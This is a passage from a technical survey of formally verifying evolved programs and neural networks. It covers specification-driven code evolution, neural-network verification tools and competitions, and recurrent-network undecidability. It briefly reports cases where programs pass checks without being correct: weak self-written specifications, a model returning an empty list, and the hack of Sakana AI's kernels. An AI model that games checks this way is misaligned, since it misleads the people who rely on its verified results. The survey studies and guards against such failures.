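Language models can write both code and proofs, so recent searches evolve the two together. *AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) evolves C functions along with their specifications and loop invariants. A candidate gets one point if the analysis tool Frama-C accepts its code and annotations, and another if Frama-C's proof plugin proves that the code meets them. A language model writes five candidates, then combines and revises them for up to five generations using Frama-C's error reports.

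At best, Luo and colleagues produced code that was proved correct in 90.36% of attempts at 56 problems, compared with 85.36% for the best rival method. The problem descriptions included the conditions and invariants that the code needed. When they described only what each function should do, their best result was 88.33%, on a set of 12 problems. The language model matters a great deal, since a small Llama model succeeded in only 7.5% of attempts at the 56 problems.

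But these figures count successful proofs, not correct programs. The search also generates the specification, and the fitness function doesn't check whether that specification matches the task, so a candidate with a very weak specification can get both points.

In *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation*, Samplawski and Cobb (2026) fixed the specification first, then evolved a program that translates readings from a pulse oximeter, a device that measures blood oxygen, into a standard format for medical records. A theorem prover scored each candidate 1 if it could prove that the output always fits the format, and 0 otherwise. In ten runs of 20 generations, 37.4% of the programs passed. On average, the first program to pass appeared in the fifth generation, after about ten minutes and at a cost of $0.18.

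The theorem covers only the format of the output. The standard format requires the oxygen level to be a number, so a program that recorded 98% for every patient would also pass. The device reports either a value from 88 to 100 or 127, which presumably means it has no valid reading, and a program that recorded this as 127% would pass too. All ten runs ended with essentially the same sensible translation, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

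In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) evolved spacecraft controllers with guarantees that hold however long the controllers run. In their docking task, the controller computes the thrust by multiplying the current position and speed by fixed numbers. Each controller comes with a certificate, a formula whose value measures how far the spacecraft is from its goal and must shrink by a fixed factor at every step. If a distance shrinks by 10% per step, it falls from one metre to below two centimetres within 38 steps and keeps shrinking. As with a loop invariant, checking a single step covers the whole run.

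The search checked the docking certificates using exact fractions, which took milliseconds. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, then confirmed the best designs. In another task, the spacecraft chased a moving target, and the theorem covered every strategy the target could use within its thrust limit, whereas a simulation could have tried only some of them.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the certificates have to be part of the search. They ran the docking search with and without a rule that retained certified candidates, keeping the objective and mutations the same. Every run with the rule produced new certified designs, but no run without it did. They later looked for certificates for the 9,399 controllers from the searches without the rule and found only two. The other controllers may still be safe, since the certificates all had one fixed form. But the result supports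 the premise that a search rewarding only performance won't favour programs that people can prove correct, and it shows that changing what the search rewards can solve this problem.

These controllers are much simpler than an evolved program with loops and registers. The search adjusted only the numbers in a fixed formula, and the docking controllers have no memory. The guarantees also depend on the model of the spacecraft. In the main docking experiments, for example, the model put no limit on thrust.

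### Using the old program as the specification

When the goal is to speed up an existing program, the old program can serve as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent to rewrite functions in Lean, which is also a programming language, and to prove that each new version gives the same result as the old one on every input. The same check could score evolved candidates, although this study did not use evolutionary search.

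The agent produced faster versions of 156 out of 189 small functions and proved them correct. In the three largest improvements, a direct formula replaced a loop that added up numbers, much as n × n could replace the odd-number loop. One of these ran 128,292 times faster. In another function, the agent used a table instead of a recursive search that tried every combination, and had to prove a lemma linking each table entry to the original recursion.

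A proof of correctness rules out the kind of hack that affected Sakana AI's kernels. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 39.5% of the GPU programs that one optimisation system had accepted.

They then translated larger programs from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean and improved 17 of them. The agent produced 92 proved rewrites, which sped up 47 of 51 typical uses. The average speedup across all 51 was 12%. The proofs show only that each new Lean function is equivalent to the old one, so the new function keeps any errors in the old one. Only tests check that the translations match the original programs, which typically still ran about six times as fast as the improved Lean versions.

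Most evolved code isn't in a language designed for proofs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes evolved code for computing on encrypted data. A human programmer reviews this code before merging it into the library. Automatically checking that it is equivalent to the original code is "currently an unsolved research problem", according to the paper.

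### Who writes the specification

When people supply the specification, language models can often write both the program and the proof. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models succeeded on 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. According to *AlgoVeri* (2026), Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an SMT solver, while a Lean proof consists of commands that guide the prover through the steps.

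Newer systems can verify harder algorithms. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code wrote specifications, loop invariants and proofs for more than thirty published algorithms, including a notoriously intricate one for analysing how a network of points is connected. But people designed these algorithms and explained why they work, and an evolved program comes with no such explanation.

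A proof is only as useful as its specification. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a prover will accept GenProg's empty list as correct. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, a model also returned an empty list when an incomplete specification required only a sorted list without duplicates.

Language models often write specifications that are too weak. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of a check that a list's length is at least zero, which passes whether or not the program works. The paper tested one model's checks on correct programs and on versions with planted faults. The model scored 0.63 out of 1 for writing checks that hold on the correct programs, but only 0.26 for checks that detect the faults.

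Planting faults in this way is a practical test of a specification. If a prover still accepts a program that someone has deliberately broken, the specification is missing a requirement. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) recommends measuring separately whether a prover accepts the code and whether the specification captures what people meant, because success on one doesn't imply success on the other.

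A stricter test is to prove that a model's specification is equivalent to one that people already trust. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that even the best models rarely succeed when a benchmark requires this. The test also requires someone to have written a trusted specification, and a new task may not have one.

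## Verifying feedforward and recurrent neural networks

A solver can check a neural network much as it checks code. A feedforward network with ReLU units is a loop-free program, so it turns into a formula as the averaging program did. The specification gives a region of allowed inputs and a region of forbidden outputs, and the solver looks for an allowed input that leads to a forbidden output.

### Two cases for every neuron

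*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) gives an example of a small network with one input x and two hidden neurons that computes ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x). It returns 4 for x = 4 and 6 for x = −3. Suppose x ranges from −5 to 5 and the specification forbids outputs of 12 or more.

Each ReLU neuron has two cases. If the sum it receives is positive, the neuron is active and passes the sum on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Once we fix the case for every neuron, the network is an ordinary linear formula, which is easy to check:

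| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | x | 0 | x | 5 |
| −5 to 0 | 0 | −x | −2x | 10 |

The two neurons can't both be active, because x would have to be positive and negative at once, and they are both inactive only at x = 0. The output therefore never exceeds 10, which proves the specification. If the specification had forbidden outputs of 8 or more, x = −4 in the lower row would have been a counterexample.

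A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so tools try to avoid splitting the problem into cases. They first calculate limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer, which is called bound propagation. In the example, each ReLU outputs between 0 and 5, so the final output is at most 5 + 2·5 = 15. This limit is correct but too loose to rule out an output of 12, because the calculation doesn't account for the neurons being unable to both output 5 for the same input.

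Bounding each ReLU with a straight line gives a better limit. For x between −5 and 5, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 5)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above the line (5 − x)/2. Adding the first line to twice the second gives 7.5 − x/2, which is at most 10 in this range, and this settles the question without any splitting.

In deeper networks the lines leave gaps too. The tool then splits one neuron into its two cases, active and inactive, recalculates the limits for each, and continues until it has proved every case safe or found a counterexample. A neuron that stays active, or stays inactive, throughout the input region never needs splitting, so small input regions are usually easier to check than large ones.

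No known verification method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, even for simple ReLU networks. The problem is hard because a logical formula can be turned into a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the condition "a or b or not c", the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. A few more neurons can detect inputs other than 0 and 1. Deciding whether all the condition neurons can output 0 at once is then the same as deciding whether the formula has a solution, which is NP-complete.

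### What current tools can handle

Researchers compare their verification tools in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 13 tools took part. The main track had 3,373 queries, with an average time limit of just over two minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Like the other leading tools, it combines linear bounds with case splitting and runs on graphics processors.

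The results varied with the type of network and question:

| Networks | Parameters | Question | Queries | Solved by the best tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Does the turn advice have certain properties? | 186 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Does the certificate hold in every state within set limits? | 12 | 100% |
| Small image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | Does the label survive small changes to an image? | 180 | 84% |
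| Classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same | 200 | 80% |

The collision-avoidance queries once took between seconds and days each, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per query.

The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, but some of the queries about it allowed only one pixel to change. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard a query is.

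Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winner and 94 from the tool in fourth place. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check. The competition doesn't yet require tools to supply a proof of such a claim, whereas the evolved SAT solvers had to supply proofs. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, while a real network rounds its results, so an input very close to the boundary may count as a counterexample on one computer and not on another.

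### Stable answers and correct answers

Most of the image queries concern whether a network's label stays the same near a given picture. A typical query for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, allows each of a picture's 3,072 colour values to move up or down by as much as 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. With five choices for each value, that is up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, different pictures. A proof covers all of them, and there are far too many to test individually. But they all look the same to a person, and the proof does not cover another photograph of the same dog.

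Training for guarantees of this kind also lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a network, trained to be easy to verify for changes of up to 2, that labelled 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, the label was both correct and provably stable. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8, these figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

Stability is also a much weaker requirement than correctness. A network that labels every picture "cat" is stable. Verifying full correctness would require a mathematical definition of a cat, and Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that we probably wouldn't need a neural network if we had such a definition.

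The difficulty comes from the task, and an evolved program that recognised cats would have the same problem. Some networks do have full specifications. Bollig gives one with three hidden neurons that computes the larger of two numbers exactly, and another of the same shape with less obvious weights:

```
0.24*ReLU(0.33*x + 0.2*y) + 0.84*ReLU(1.13*y - 0.1*x)
    + 0.97*ReLU(1.03*x - 1.03*y) + 0.07
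```

It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It seems to approximate the larger input. We can turn this into a specification by requiring the output to be within 1 of the larger input for inputs between 0 and 100.

Splitting into cases shows that this is false. While the middle neuron is active, the error is at most 0.69. The neuron becomes inactive when x is more than 11.3 times y, and the error then grows to as much as 7.9. For x = 100 and y = 0, the network returns 107.9. All three of Bollig's sample inputs are in the region where the middle neuron is active.

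### Unrolling a recurrent network

The simplest recurrent network that Jacoby and colleagues describe stores one number h, which starts at 0. At each step the network reads an input x, replaces h with ReLU(h + x), and outputs the result. The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 give the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0.

Suppose all inputs are between −3 and 3, and we want to know whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. Unrolling turns the network into a feedforward one with five copies of the neuron and five inputs, which an ordinary verifier can check. Each step adds at most 3, so the output can't exceed 15.

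The unrolled network grows in proportion to the number of steps, which may reach the hundreds in speech recognition, and the time to verify it can grow exponentially with its size. Even so, according to Jacoby and colleagues, unrolling was the only general method for verifying recurrent networks before 2020.

They replaced it with a loop invariant. In the example, the invariant is that h is at most 3(t − 1) at the start of step t. This is true at step 1, when h is 0. If it is true at step t, the new h is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it is also true at step t + 1. To prove the original claim, a verifier then needs to examine only one copy of the network, with t and h as extra inputs. At the start of step 5, h is at most 12, so the output after that step is at most 15.

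The tool finds the invariants automatically by trying limits of the form "a constant times (t − 1)" and adjusting the constant. If the constant is too small, the invariant fails its own check, and if it is too large, the invariant is too weak to prove the property. This is harder with several stored values, because the limit on each may depend on the limits on the others.

The tool took 2.5 seconds on a small speaker-recognition network run for 180 steps, while a tool based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours. Jacoby and colleagues also tried 2,850 stability queries on six networks of about 220 neurons, for up to 20 steps. They proved 1,919 of them (67%), with a median time of 5.39 seconds, and the rest were inconclusive. The method proved fewer properties for longer runs because its limits on the stored values rise with every step, while the actual values in these networks usually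 stopped growing.

### Guarantees for inputs of any length

Later methods have made the limits tighter. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, note that errors in approximate limits can build up from step to step. They split neurons into cases only at the time steps that matter most for the property being checked, which let them verify more inputs than they could with approximation alone.

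Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, instead calculate the most a change in the inputs can alter the output. On a simulated system of tanks, these limits stayed reasonably tight for longer sequences. They also warn that people often underestimate the effect of errors in the initial stored values, a kind of error that a stateless network can't have.

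Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, prove guarantees that hold for inputs of any length. They study layers like those in Mamba, a language-model design that stores a fixed amount of information however long the text is. Each stored number h follows the rule h := a·h + u, where a is between 0 and 1, and both a and u depend on the layer's recent inputs but not on h. Suppose a is never more than 0.9 and u is always between −1 and 1. If h is between −10 and 10 before a step, its size afterwards is at most 0.9·10 + 1 = 10. Since h starts at 0, it stays in this range at every step.

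Simple intervals fail even for some recurrent networks whose memory fades. Xie and Alanwar give an example with two stored numbers, which we can plot as a point on a plane. Each step turns the point 45 degrees about the origin, moves it 15% closer, and then adds half of a small input to each number. If the inputs are never larger than 0.01, the point stays within 0.05 of the origin forever.

A verifier that keeps a separate interval for each number is tracking an upright box. Each turn tilts the box, so the verifier needs a larger upright box to contain it. This enlargement outweighs the shrinking, so the limits grow by about 20% per step and allow values up to 227 after 50 steps. Tracking a circle instead solves the problem, because a circle doesn't change shape when it turns. The network was easy to predict, and verification failed because of the shape the verifier used.

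LSTMs, the type of recurrent network in the robot comparison, have no such simple remedy. In the trained LSTM and similar networks that Xie and Alanwar tested, the intervals became useless after a few dozen words or word fragments.

Even for Mamba-type layers, the main practical guarantees for long inputs are limited to a document that follows any number of repetitions of the same passage, with small alterations that can differ between repetitions. Xie and Alanwar trained small models to have this guarantee on one task. Models of a simpler design called minGRU stayed over 80% accurate in every run, but Mamba models fell below 78% in two of three runs. The guarantees also assume exact arithmetic, so they don't strictly apply to a deployed network that rounds its results.

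### Undecidable questions about recurrent networks

No method can verify every recurrent network, because recurrent networks can be Turing complete. Cabessa and Strozecki (2023), in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, credit Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag with proving Turing completeness in the 1990s for networks with rational weights. One of Siegelmann and Sontag's networks has 886 hidden units and can simulate any Turing machine, at one machine step per network step.

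A network with a fixed number of neurons can do this because a single exact number can store any amount of data. To store the bits 1, 0 and 1, we write 3 for each 1 and 1 for each 0, which gives 0.313 in base 4, or 0.859375 in decimal. To read the first bit, we multiply by 4, which gives 3.4375. The result is between 3 and 4 if the first bit is 1, and between 1 and 2 if it is 0, whatever bits follow. Because of the gap between 2 and 3, two neurons can extract the bit from a stored number x as ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3). Subtracting 3 from 3.4375 leaves 0.4375, which stores the remaining bits, 0 and 1.

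The number therefore works as a stack of unlimited depth. Two such stacks can serve as a Turing machine's tape, one for each side of the head.

The trick soon fails on a real computer, because an ordinary 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for only 26 stored bits in this format. Cabessa and Strozecki also cite proofs that networks whose neurons can only be on or off are equivalent to finite-state machines, and that noise in the neurons reduces the computational power of recurrent networks to that of finite-state machines or less.

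Siegelmann and Sontag's network can keep computing for any length of time after it has read its input. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) studies networks that must stop as soon as the input ends. These networks read a text one symbol at a time and give a probability for each possible next symbol, including a symbol that ends the text. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities given to the symbols that occur in it, including the end symbol.

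Finding the probability of a given text is easy because the number of steps equals the text's length. But Chen and colleagues proved that several questions about all texts are undecidable. No method can always tell whether two such recurrent networks give every text the same probability, or find the smallest network equivalent to a given one. By contrast, one can compare two feedforward ReLU networks by joining them into a single network that outputs their difference, then using a verifier to check whether its output is ever nonzero.

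It is also undecidable whether the probabilities of all finite texts add up to 1. The proof uses a network that can imitate one step of a machine for each symbol it reads. If the machine never stops, the network becomes less and less likely to end the text, and all finite texts together have a probability of less than 15%. If the machine stops, the network becomes more and more likely to end the text, and the probabilities add up to 1. A method that could always tell whether the probabilities add up to 1 could therefore solve the halting problem.

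Limiting length makes such questions decidable, though often still hard. For example, finding the most probable text becomes NP-complete if its length can't exceed some fixed power of the problem's size.

### How the number of steps changes the difficulty

A theorem from November 2026 shows how the difficulty depends on the number of steps alone. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a feedforward ReLU network with four inputs, four outputs and at most four neurons in each layer. The network's output repeatedly becomes its next input, with no other input added. The question is whether any starting point in a given region ever leads to a forbidden region.

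| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| Written in unary, with one stroke per step | NP-complete | Unrolling gives a feedforward network of manageable size, and the question is about as hard as for other feedforward networks |
| Written in binary, so that ten digits are enough for 1,000 steps | NEXP-complete | A short question can be about an enormous number of steps, and no method can answer every such question quickly |
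| None | Undecidable | Running the network can show that it reaches the forbidden region, but no method can always show that it never does |

The choice between unary and binary matters because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input. A limit of a million steps is a million digits long in unary, so a verifier that takes a million steps counts as fast. The same limit takes only 20 digits in binary, so that verifier would count as slow.

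NEXP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that its hardest problems have no fast general method. Most researchers expect the same of NP-complete problems, but nobody has settled this question, known as P versus NP.

The proof stores a Turing machine's tape in base 4, as before, with one number for each side of the head. One of these numbers also holds the machine's current state, and a third number holds intermediate results. A fourth is needed because a verifier's starting region is a solid block, and most points in it have 0s or 2s among their base-4 digits, so they don't represent any tape. The network might reach the forbidden region from one of these points, and the verifier's answer would then be uninformative about the machine. The fourth number therefore stays at zero only while every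 digit the network reads is a 1 or a 3, and it never returns to zero after rising. The forbidden region includes only points where this number is zero.

The theorem describes the worst case, and its hardest examples are networks built to imitate Turing machines, so it doesn't show that a trained network is hard to verify. Bournez and colleagues believe that the two harder rows of the table don't apply to networks whose steps never move two points further apart.

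The construction also depends on exact arithmetic. Reading a digit multiplies a number, and any error in it, by 4. In an ordinary 64-bit number, a rounding error of 2⁻⁵³ grows to one half after 26 such steps. If the network stores its four numbers in 64 bits each, it has at most 2²⁵⁶ states, so the question is decidable in principle, as it is for any program with finite memory.

### Feedforward networks inside loops

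Bournez and colleagues' network is feedforward, and the loop is outside it. Many feedforward networks are used this way. When a network steers a machine, its output changes the machine's position and speed, which become part of its next input. Although the controller is stateless, it and the machine together form an iterated system.

A proof about a single pass may therefore miss the behaviour that matters most. Suppose a cart should stay at position 0. At each time step, a network reads the cart's position p and moves it by −1.5p. The next position is p − 1.5p = −0.5p, so the cart swings from side to side but soon settles near 0. If the network uses 2.5 instead of 1.5, the next position is −1.5p, and a cart that starts one centimetre from 0 is 58 centimetres away after ten steps. Both networks meet the specification that every move is in the direction of 0.

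The same applies to the collision-avoidance networks. Each of the 186 queries is about a single piece of advice, but the advice changes where the aircraft goes. So a proof about each piece of advice does not by itself show that the aircraft stay apart.

An invariant can cover the whole run here too. For the cart, it is enough to prove that its distance from 0 at least halves at every step. An ordinary verifier can check this because it involves only one pass through the network and the rule for the cart's movement. VNN-COMP includes queries of this type. Ladner and colleagues describe one set in which a small drone's controller, a ReLU model of its motion, and a function that should decrease as the drone settles have only 275 parameters in total. The proof applies to the model, which only approximates the drone's real motion.

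The safety certificates in the table of results work in a similar way. Each query checks whether the region of states that a certificate marks as safe lies within the safety limits, and whether the system can ever leave that region. Three tools solved all 12 queries, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The systems have only two to six state variables.

A language model also writes text in a loop. It chooses a word or word fragment, adds it to the text, and reads the longer text to choose the next one. Each choice takes a fixed number of layers, but the number of choices may not be known in advance, and the growing text acts as memory. A proof that a small change to the question leaves the first word of the answer unchanged doesn't cover the rest of the answer. Bournez and colleagues also cite Merrill and Sabharwal, who showed that transformers, the networks behind most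 language models, can compute more as the number of written reasoning steps grows. But Schuurmans pointed out that a model with a fixed limit on the length of the text is still a finite-state machine.

Choosing a feedforward network as a controller therefore doesn't avoid the problem of repeated steps. The usual model of a pole on a cart has four state variables: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed. An invariant has to cover these four numbers when a stateless network controls the pole, and seven when the evolved cart-pole program does, because the program also stores three numbers.

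## Restrictions that keep loops and memory but make checking easier

Storing three numbers makes the cart-pole program's invariant larger, but the program never stores more than three and does the same small amount of work at every step. A program that can loop without limit and write anywhere in memory is much harder to check. Many restrictions fall between these two cases, and each makes some proof or test possible by ruling out some programs.

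### Step limits

A step limit stops any run that reaches a chosen number of steps, so every run ends with either an answer or a report that the program ran out of time. A limit also makes complete proofs possible in principle, because a solver can check the unrolled program for every input of a given size. However, the formula the solver must check grows with the limit, so a limit of a billion steps is little help.

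The limit can cut off a correct but slow program. Bubble sort makes 499,500 comparisons to sort 1,000 numbers, so a search with a limit of 100,000 steps would reject it. For some tasks, no limit is high enough. The Collatz loop, for example, exceeds any limit T when it starts from 2ᵀ⁺¹, because it then takes T + 1 steps. Raising the limit also makes every candidate that never halts run longer before it is stopped.

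A program that stays within the limit can still give wrong answers, as one that immediately returns 0 often would. A limit on instructions also doesn't stop programs that wait without executing any, like GenProg's sleeping program. A controller needs a safe action to take when its time runs out, such as braking, and that action has to be checked too.

### Loops with a bound fixed on entry

A less blunt restriction is to allow only loops whose number of passes is known before the first pass starts. Push, the language of most of the stack-based programs that Sobania and colleagues surveyed, has the instruction EXEC.DO\*TIMES for such loops. If a language has only loops of this kind, every program in it ends. The number of passes left serves as a ranking function, so nobody has to search for one.

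But the end may be a long way off:

```
x = 1
repeat n times:
    m = x
    x = 1
    repeat m times:
        x = 2*x
return x
```

For n from 1 to 4, this program returns 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. For n = 5, it returns a number with 19,729 digits, and for n = 6, the inner loop would have to run that number of times. A stricter rule avoids this by limiting each loop to at most one pass per input element. Three nested loops over a list of 100 numbers then take at most a million passes.

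Bounded loops don't make correctness decidable. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs some other program p for n steps, and returns 1 if p has stopped and 0 if it hasn't. This program always ends, and it returns 0 for every n exactly when p never stops. A method that could check this for all programs with bounded loops would therefore solve the halting problem.

The restriction also excludes some programs that always end. All the bounded-loop programs that turn one whole number into another can be put in a numbered list. A program that takes n, runs the nth program on input n and adds 1 always ends, but it isn't on the list, because its output for n differs from the nth program's. A more practical loss is the Collatz step counter, since nobody knows what bound to give its loop.

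### Recursion on shorter lists

A function that calls itself can run forever, but not if each call receives a shorter list than the last. The most common pattern of this kind is the fold, which combines a list's elements one at a time. *Fantastic Morphisms and Where to Find Them* (2022) shows that a list's length is a fold, and so is `map`, which applies the same operation to every element. According to *The Search for Constrained Random Generators* (2025), folds can express all primitive-recursive functions over lists, which are essentially those that bounded loops can compute.

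Fernandes, de Franca and Francesquini (2024), in *Origami*, proposed evolving programs by filling the gaps in patterns like this, known as recursion schemes. The fold that counts the odd numbers in a list has two gaps, which are the expressions on the right:

```
empty list:               0
x, then a shorter list:   (x mod 2) + (result for the shorter list)
```

For the list 3, 4, 5, the fold starts from the end and gets 1, 1 and then 2. The proof that it is correct also has two parts. The first is that an empty list contains no odd numbers. The second is that if the result for the shorter list is right, adding 1 for an odd x or 0 for an even x gives the right result for the longer one. Neither part contains a loop, and nobody has to guess an invariant because the specification, applied to the shorter list, serves as one.

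Evolution can still fill the gaps wrongly. *Going Bananas!* (Fernandes, de França and Francesquini, 2024) describes a program for averaging n numbers that passed all its training tests but failed some hidden ones. It should have started from 0 and added x/n for each number x. Instead, it started from the last number if that was negative, and added max(x − r, x)/n, where r was the result so far. This works for any list of one or two numbers and for any list without negative numbers, but for 0, 0, −9 it gives −4 instead of −3. An attempted proof would fail at the first part, because the starting value should always be 0.

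Fernandes (2025), in *Functional Program Synthesis with Higher-Order Functions and Recursion Schemes*, tested a later version of the system on 71 problems, running 30 searches for each scheme tried. The table groups the problems by the scheme used in a hand-written solution, and counts a problem as solved if at least one search with that scheme found a program that passed all the hidden tests.

| Scheme | Always ends? | Problems solved |
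|---|---|---|
| No recursion | Yes | 15 of 15 |
| Fold | Yes | 18 of 22 |
| Fold that can look up all its earlier results | Yes | 3 of 4 |
| Fold that builds a function, for problems with two inputs | Yes, but may take exponential time | 4 of 7 |
| Fold after a first pass that carries information forward | Yes | 3 of 7 |
| Unfold, which builds a list from a starting value | No | 2 of 3 |
| Unfold followed by fold | No | 3 of 8 |

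We can't tell from these figures how much guaranteed termination helps, because the schemes lower in the table tend to suit harder problems. Some also have more gaps to fill, such as an unfold followed by a fold, which has five.

Recursion on shorter lists can still be far too slow, as in the fourth scheme. Some searches produced programs that call the function for the shorter list twice, one call inside the other. A list of 20 elements then leads to 2²⁰ calls, or about a million. Fernandes counts this as non-termination, although the run eventually ends. The system therefore also had a limit of 10,000 operations, which fewer than 0.5% of candidates reached.

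Unfolds need a limit for a different reason, because their stopping condition may never become true. In *Origami*, Fernandes and colleagues solve the Collatz counting problem by hand with an unfold that lists the sequence and a fold that counts it. The fold obviously ends, but proving that the unfold always ends would mean proving the Collatz conjecture. The scheme also didn't prevent an ordinary mistake. Their program merges each tripling step with the halving after it, so it counts six terms from 3 instead of the eight in the usual sequence 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

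### What recursion schemes cost the search

Fernandes and colleagues also compared an existing method from *HOTGP* (2023), which evolves typed programs without side effects, with a version that could only fill in a fold template. With the fold, the success rate rose from 50% to 100% on counting odd numbers, and from 0% to 94% on a problem that involves doubling the letters in a text. On averaging a list, it fell from 80% to 0% because the template didn't suit the problem. A restriction can therefore make a search much better or prevent it from succeeding, so someone has to choose the scheme or try several.

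The system in *Going Bananas!* tries several schemes in turn. It solved 19 of 29 standard problems at least once, while the best version of PushGP, which evolves Push programs, solved 24. But the *Going Bananas!* system was more consistent, solving 10 problems in at least three quarters of its searches, compared with 8 for PushGP. The 2025 version of the system solved 22 of the 29, and 15 of them in at least three quarters of its searches. Part of this gain came from ready-made functions such as `sum`, which meant that averaging no longer needed recursion.

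*DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that searched without such templates. The system builds up a library of functions as it solves problems, and it started with general recursion but no ready-made folds. It solved all 20 of its basic programming tasks after about five days on 64 processors. It reinvented the fold, then the unfold, and defined its other recursive functions in terms of these two. For those tasks, at least, restricting the system to folds and unfolds would not have reduced what it could solve.

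One can also restrict how programs recombine. Woodward (2003), in *Evolving Turing Complete representations*, points out that ordinary recombination can split instructions that work together in a loop. Woodward proposed cutting programs only at the boundaries of modules, which makes offspring more likely to stop by themselves. This saves time in testing, but the language is still Turing complete, so the restriction doesn't guarantee that offspring will stop.

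The functional programs in the Origami studies also have no side effects, so one test can't affect the next, and a program can't delete the evaluator's files, as one of GenProg's did. *Why Functional Program Synthesis Matters (In the Realm of Genetic Programming)* (2022) found that evolved programs in Haskell, a functional language, did better on unseen data than those in the other language tested, and were often easier to interpret. However, a program that needs memory between inputs has to receive its old state as an input and return the new one.

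### A proof that recursion made possible

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, found that adding recursion to a neural network made proofs about it easier. They used the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, an LSTM network that works on an external scratch pad. At each step, the network reads a small part of the pad and chooses a subprogram to call or a simple action, such as writing a digit or moving a pointer. Every call starts with the network's internal memory set to zero, and the caller's memory is restored when the call ends.

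For school addition, the original version handles all the columns in a single call. The network's memory changes with each column, so a sum with more digits can put it into a state that no test has covered. In the recursive version, the program adds one column, moves left and calls itself. The new call starts with an empty memory and reads any carried 1 from the pad. Each call takes a fixed number of steps and involves only two neighbouring columns, however long the numbers are.

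This leaves a finite number of cases. Two columns with two digits each, with or without a carry from the right, give 20,000 combinations, and with the special cases at the ends of the numbers the complete set had 20,181 sums. Cai and colleagues ran the network on all of them and compared every step with a correct program. Because every longer sum consists of the same cases, passing these tests proves that the network adds numbers of any length. (They assumed that both numbers have the same number of digits and no leading zeros, but say that both assumptions can be removed.)

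For the sorting tasks, a single well-chosen list of ten numbers covered all the cases, and for putting the points of a network of arrows in order, 73 examples did. Recursion also helped the networks cope with longer inputs than they had trained on:

| Task | Longest training list | Test length | Correct without recursion | Correct with recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 2 | 3 | 6.7% | 100% |
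| Bubble sort | 2 | 20 | 0% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 5 | 7 | 100% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 5 | 20 | 30% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from 30 random lists. For addition, both versions passed every test, on numbers of up to 5,000 digits, but only the recursive one could be proved correct.

The memory reset, rather than recursion itself, made the proof possible. A function that calls itself as its last action is equivalent to a loop, so an addition loop that cleared the network's memory after each column would allow the same proof. Results on bubble sort support this reading. Bubble sort has three loops, and when Cai and colleagues made only the outermost one recursive, the network still failed on every list of eight numbers because its memory kept changing inside the other two.

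The method requires training the network on complete step-by-step records of a correct program, and the proof shows only that the network copies that program. It also requires limiting the network's inputs. For the bubble sort proof, Cai and colleagues had to give the network the result of comparing two numbers instead of the numbers themselves. An earlier version of quicksort worked just as well in tests, but its extra functions and observations made the full set of cases hard to work out. If the inputs were photographs of handwritten digits, there would be far too many cases to run.

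The 2018 survey *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* highlighted the proof of correctness. It also noted that two other neural designs of the time couldn't recurse in this way because their modules were fixed in advance rather than learned.

### Memory resets and controllers with few states

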